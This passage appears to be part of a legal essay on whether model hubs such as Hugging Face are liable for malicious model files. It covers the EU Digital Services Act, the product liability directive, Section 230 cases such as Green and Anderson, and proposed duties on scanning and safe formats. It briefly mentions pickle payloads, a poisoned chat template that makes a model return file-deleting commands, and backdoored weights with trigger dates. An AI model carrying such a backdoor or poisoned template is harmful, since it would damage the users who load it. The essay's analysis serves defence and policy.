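If the photo app sent pictures to the hub and the hub ran the model, a pickle payload would attack the hub's computers and could not reach the customers' disks. A poisoned chat template could still make the model send back a command to delete files. The hub would struggle to argue that it had only stored the model, because it also ran it.

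### The EU's hosting exemption

Article 6 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) exempts a host from liability for illegal content that it does not know about. Against a claim for damages, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A host that learns of illegal content keeps the exemption if it acts "expeditiously" to remove or block it. The act does not set a deadline in hours or days.

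Illegal content means any information that breaks EU law or a member state's law. The stranger's model would qualify if uploading it was a crime under the national laws against distributing attack software, but a researcher's harmless demonstration might not qualify.

The hub in the photo-app case had received no complaint, so it would probably be exempt from liability for storing the model. Recital 17, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Liability of providers of intermediary services*, applies the exemption to "any type of liability", so it blocks both strict-liability and negligence claims. Under the same recital, losing the exemption does not by itself make a host liable. The customers would still need a claim under another law, such as negligence law.

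A hub also would not lose the exemption merely because it had failed to scan the file. Article 8 forbids member states from imposing a general duty to monitor what users store. Article 7 protects hosts that choose to look for illegal content, provided they do so diligently and in good faith. Without that protection, a hub might avoid scanning for fear of losing the exemption.

A host can lose the exemption by playing an "active role" that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* traces this test to two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, *Google France* and *L'Oréal v. eBay*. In *L'Oréal* (2011), the court held that a marketplace plays an active role when it helps sellers improve or promote their offers. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), however, it held that automatic indexing, a search function and personalised recommendations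 do not by themselves show that a platform knows about particular illegal videos. By that reasoning, a hub should not lose its exemption for running an automatic trending list, but it might if its staff published an article recommending the poisoned model.

The legal scholar van de Kerkhof argues that the court's rulings have widened the exemption while hosts have become more powerful and better at moderating content. He would narrow it by tying it to duties of care. A model hub could then lose the exemption for ignoring a cheap, well-known precaution, even if nobody had reported the file.

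### What gives a hub knowledge

Under Article 16, a host must let anyone report illegal content electronically. A complete report gives the exact location of the content, explains why it is illegal, includes the sender's name and email address, and states that the sender believes the report is accurate. The host is then treated as knowing about the illegal content if a diligent host could recognise the illegality from the report "without a detailed legal examination".

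That test is easier to apply to some malicious models than to others. A report should be enough if it lists the instructions in a pickle file and points to the command that erases the disk, but not if it says only that the model "behaves strangely". A report of a backdoor in the weights is harder, because confirming it may take days of technical work but hardly any legal work. Recital 22 helps the hub in that case, because its standard is whether a diligent business could "reasonably identify" the illegal content from the report.

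The exemption also depends on how quickly the hub acts after a report. Suppose the photo-app firm downloads the model on Monday, a researcher sends a precise report on Wednesday, and the hub removes the model on Thursday. The hub should keep its exemption. If the hub instead ignores the report for a month and a second firm downloads the model in the third week, the hub will probably not be exempt from liability to the second firm's customers. The delay does little to help the first firm's customers make a claim, since their firm had already downloaded the model before the report arrived.

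A hub can also gain knowledge from its own investigations, so a scanner's alarm might count as knowledge. Hugging Face sometimes marks a file as unsafe but leaves it online. A claimant would argue that the label proves the hub was aware of the danger. The hub could answer that most such alarms are probably false, so an alarm alone does not make illegality apparent. That answer seems right for an unreviewed alarm, but it would fail once an employee had confirmed that the file contained malicious code.

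The DSA offers victims some help even when the hub is exempt. Article 10 sets conditions for official orders to reveal information about a user. Such an order might identify the stranger, but the hub only has to hand over what it has already collected. Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users who frequently upload manifestly illegal content, after a warning. This would have little effect on an attacker who opens a new account for each model. Article 54 lets users of a service claim compensation for losses caused by a breach of the act, such as failing to provide a working way to report files. That would help the firm more than its customers, who never used the hub.

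### When a platform counts as a distributor

Article 8(4) of the European Union's product liability directive extends the distributor's duty to name a supplier within a month to online platforms that let consumers make contracts with traders. The duty applies only if the platform presents the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think the platform itself, or someone under its control, was supplying it. Under Recital 38, a platform that acts as a mere intermediary keeps the Digital Services Act's exemption from liability, but one that acts as a manufacturer, importer or distributor is liable as one.

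Article 8(4) probably does not apply to Hugging Face, because the stranger was probably not a trader, the model's page shows the uploader's account name, and the app's customers made no contract there. It is more likely to apply to an app store that sold them the photo app, if the store presented the app as its own. Even then, the store could avoid liability by promptly naming the firm, provided the firm is based in the EU. The rule mainly exposes platforms to liability when nobody in Europe can trace their sellers.

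A claimant might argue instead that the hub is an ordinary distributor, because it supplies software for free as part of a profitable business. But under recital 20 of the Cyber Resilience Act, merely hosting software on an open repository does not make it available on the market, and the operator becomes a distributor only if it supplies the software commercially. Hugging Face sells paid accounts on the same platform, so it is debatable whether it does so. If any paid feature turned a repository into a distributor, however, recital 20 would protect very few large repositories. A court interpreting the product liability directive does not have to follow the recital, though the two laws define market supply in nearly the same words.

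### Section 230 and a program that froze a computer

American law protects hubs more strongly. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. This protection does not depend on the service removing content after a complaint.

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a man's argument that the service should be liable for defamatory messages once it had notice of them. California's Supreme Court later agreed, giving distributors with notice the same immunity as publishers, according to Internet Library, a digest of internet cases. Online services therefore don't face the liability that traditional libel law can impose on a newsagent who has notice of defamatory material.

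The closest precedent for a malicious model file is the Third Circuit's *Green v. America Online* (2003). John Green was in an AOL chat room when another user sent a "punter", a program designed to disrupt someone else's computer. His machine froze, and he said he lost five hours of work and about $400. Green and others reported the user, and Green sent AOL more evidence at its request. By his account, AOL took no effective action.

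Green argued that the punter was not "information" because it conveyed no knowledge and only stopped his machine. The court disagreed, noting that dictionaries list "signal" as one meaning of "information". It held that monitoring, screening and deleting content are a publisher's work, so Section 230 barred a claim that AOL had done them carelessly. Green's contract claim also failed, because AOL's terms disclaimed responsibility for what other users sent and its community guidelines gave him no rights.

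A pickle payload is a harmful program from another user, much like the punter in *Green*, so that ruling would be a serious obstacle for the photo-app customers. A US court could rule for the hub even if it had ignored a precise report. In the EU, ignoring one would probably lose the hub its exemption. *Green* binds federal courts in Delaware, where Hugging Face is incorporated, but it is more than twenty years old, and Green argued the appeal without a lawyer.

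### Recommendations after *Anderson v. TikTok*

The same appeals court, the Third Circuit, took a narrower view of Section 230 immunity in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after imitating a "Blackout Challenge" video, in which people choke themselves. Her mother alleged that TikTok's software had recommended the video to Nylah. The court held that Section 230 did not bar claims about the recommendation, because the recommendation was TikTok's own expression and not merely another user's. The court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court ruling from the same year that treated some curated feeds as a platform's own protected speech. The decision let the case continue but did not find TikTok liable.

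The court acknowledged that its ruling might be in tension with *Green*, but said that *Green* did not involve recommendations. It also suggested that the answer might differ if the child had found the video by searching. Most developers who load a model by name are more like a user who searches, so *Anderson* would seldom help their customers. The customers would have a stronger argument if the photo-app firm had picked the model from a trending list. But Hugging Face could reply that a list based on likes and downloads reflects only what users do, and *Moody* left open whether such a ranking is the platform's own speech.

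In a separate opinion, Judge Paul Matey would have gone further in one respect. He accepted that Section 230 protects TikTok for hosting videos, but not for distributing ones it knew could be harmful. Under his approach, which resembles the EU rule, a model hub that left a file online after a convincing report could face a claim. This is one judge's view, and it conflicts with *Zeran*.

Both opponents and supporters of the outcome in *Anderson* have criticised the court's reasoning. Law professor Eric Goldman's post *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* (2024) objects to holding "the wrong entities" liable. *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (McBrien, 2024), written for the privacy group EPIC, agrees with the outcome but not with the reasoning. The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025),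 holding that Section 230 barred claims that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise a mass murderer. A hub's liability could therefore depend on where the customers sue.

Congress could remove the immunity altogether. In December 2025, Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 after a two-year delay. Even after a repeal, to hold the hub liable, the photo-app customers would have to show that it owed a duty of care to people who had never visited its website and that it had been careless.

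### Hugging Face's rules and how it enforces them

Hugging Face's content policy forbids material that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code" (quoted in ConductAtlas, *Hugging Face Content Policy*). The company can remove such material and suspend the account behind it, and users can challenge its decisions. An older version of its terms describes them as a binding agreement with anyone who uses the site (Hugging Face, 2022). Disclaimers in such terms might therefore limit a claim by the photo-app firm, but they could not bind the firm's customers, who never agreed to them.

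Hugging Face generally acted quickly once someone had identified the malicious files described earlier. It has been less consistent with models that help people harm others. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the hub held more than 6,500 models labelled as uncensored or stripped of their safeguards. In early October it removed one advertised for offensive cyberattacks but left others with similar descriptions online, and did not explain the difference. Most of these models do not attack the computer that opens them, and removing a model's safeguards doesn't prove that its maker designed it for crime. The difference in treatment still matters in the EU, where Article 14 of the DSA requires hosts to enforce their own rules diligently and objectively.

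Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found a similar pattern with models for making sexual images of celebrities. The prolific uploaders it reviewed still had their accounts when the article appeared. A spokesperson said Hugging Face was always working to identify forbidden content and asked people to report it, but did not say whether the company was acting proactively on this problem. Waiting for reports is fairly safe legally, especially in the United States, but it works badly for hidden payloads because most users cannot see them and so cannot report them.

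### What Nvidia's purchase would change

Nvidia's agreed purchase of Hugging Face could change how the liability exemptions apply to some models. The EU exemption does not cover a provider's own information, so if Nvidia took over running the hub, it could not claim the exemption for models it had made. The purchase would not automatically transfer Hugging Face's liabilities to Nvidia, since a parent company is generally not liable for a subsidiary's debts.

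Huang promises that Hugging Face will remain open to every model builder and will not require Nvidia's chips. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a Justice Department inquiry into whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a "fundamental distribution point for AI". The inquiry concerns competition rather than malware. Still, developers may find it harder to leave a hub with poor security if its owner also supplies their chips and software, and the hub would then be under less pressure to improve.

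### Should hubs have to do more?

The first argument for greater liability is that a hub can check a model in less time than its users would spend in total. If a check takes ten minutes and 600 people download the model, they would spend 100 hours checking it individually, while the hub could do the same check once. The hub can also block further downloads, which no single user can do.

False alarms do not weaken this argument much. At a 1% error rate, a full scan of Hugging Face would produce about 32,000 of them. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take roughly 5,300 hours, or three years of work for one person. If each review took two hours because the reviewer had to read a library's source code, the hub would need about 38 people for a year. New uploads would add to the work, but Hugging Face, worth $12.9 billion, could afford it. A small hub might not be able to, and a duty that closed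 small hubs would leave developers more dependent on the largest one.

Hubs also profit from strangers' uploads. Downloads are mostly free, but the huge collection of models attracts the companies that pay for accounts and computing, and it surely explains much of the price Nvidia agreed to pay. This profit is a good reason to expect a hub to spend money on safety, but a weaker reason to make it pay for every loss, since it earns almost nothing from any one malicious file and did not know what was in it.

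The third premise, that victims cannot check for themselves, is plainly true of the photo app's customers but much less true of the firm, which chose the model and could have opened it with a restricted loader. EU customers can already claim against the firm without proving carelessness, so making the hub liable too would matter mainly if the firm had no money. Hub liability would matter more to people who download a model directly and have only an anonymous uploader to sue. For victims who cannot recover damages from anyone, Article 8(5) of the directive lets member states use compensation schemes, preferably without public money. A levy on large hubs could fund such a scheme, although member states would have to decide whether it should cover free software that the directive otherwise excludes.

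The argument also depends on liability making hubs check files better, but hubs might host fewer files instead. A hub that had to pay for every missed payload would have good reason to reject unusual models, unknown authors and security research, because it would lose almost nothing by removing a harmless model, even though the model's author may lose months of work. Hubs can reduce this harm with appeals and clear exceptions. GitHub's *Active Malware or Exploits* policy, for example, bans using the site to deliver malware in an attack but allows material for security research.

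These objections are a strong case against making a hub strictly liable for everything it stores, but a much weaker one against making it liable only when it neglects a few precise duties.

### Scanning, safe defaults and removing copies

| Duty | What it would stop | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan every upload and review the alarms | Many crude payloads in pickle files, code and templates | Well-hidden payloads and backdoored weights | Staff time and wrongly blocked models |
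| Offer safe formats by default | Payloads in pickle files, for users who keep the default | Custom model code, templates and backdoored weights | Converting old models |
| Remove copies of known malicious files | The same file under another name | Copies with even small changes | Very little |

A duty to scan covers the most kinds of attack, but it is the hardest to define. A law that required only "a scanner" would let a hub comply by running a poor one, and a law that named a particular tool would soon be out of date. A scanning duty might also conflict with the DSA's ban on general monitoring duties, so the EU would probably have to amend that act first. A duty to review serious alarms within a fixed time would be easier to enforce, at least for hubs that already scan.

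Under a duty to set safe defaults, the hub would offer the safetensors version first and ask users to take a deliberate extra step to get a pickle file. Some models cannot move to safetensors, and their authors would need time to adapt or an exception. The hub also cannot control every program that downloads from it, though Hugging Face maintains the most popular one. This duty seems the best place to start because it puts little burden on the hub and produces no false accusations, since no one has to decide whether a file is malicious.

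A duty to remove copies of a malicious file should be the least controversial. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* shows why removing one copy may not be enough. After another hub, Civitai, banned these models, its users organised to save them and reuploaded them to Hugging Face. Matching hashes would find exact copies with almost no errors. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to order a host to remove identical copies of illegal content, and near-identical ones that it can find without assessing them afresh. Such orders do not count as general monitoring.

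An attacker can defeat a hash match on the whole file by changing one byte, but a hub could also compare parts of files. It would then detect a poisoned chat template reused with different weights. Hubs could also share hashes with one another, and the copy that survived on Ollama shows that they need to. They could warn people who downloaded the file while logged in, and some of them could then delete it before its trigger date.
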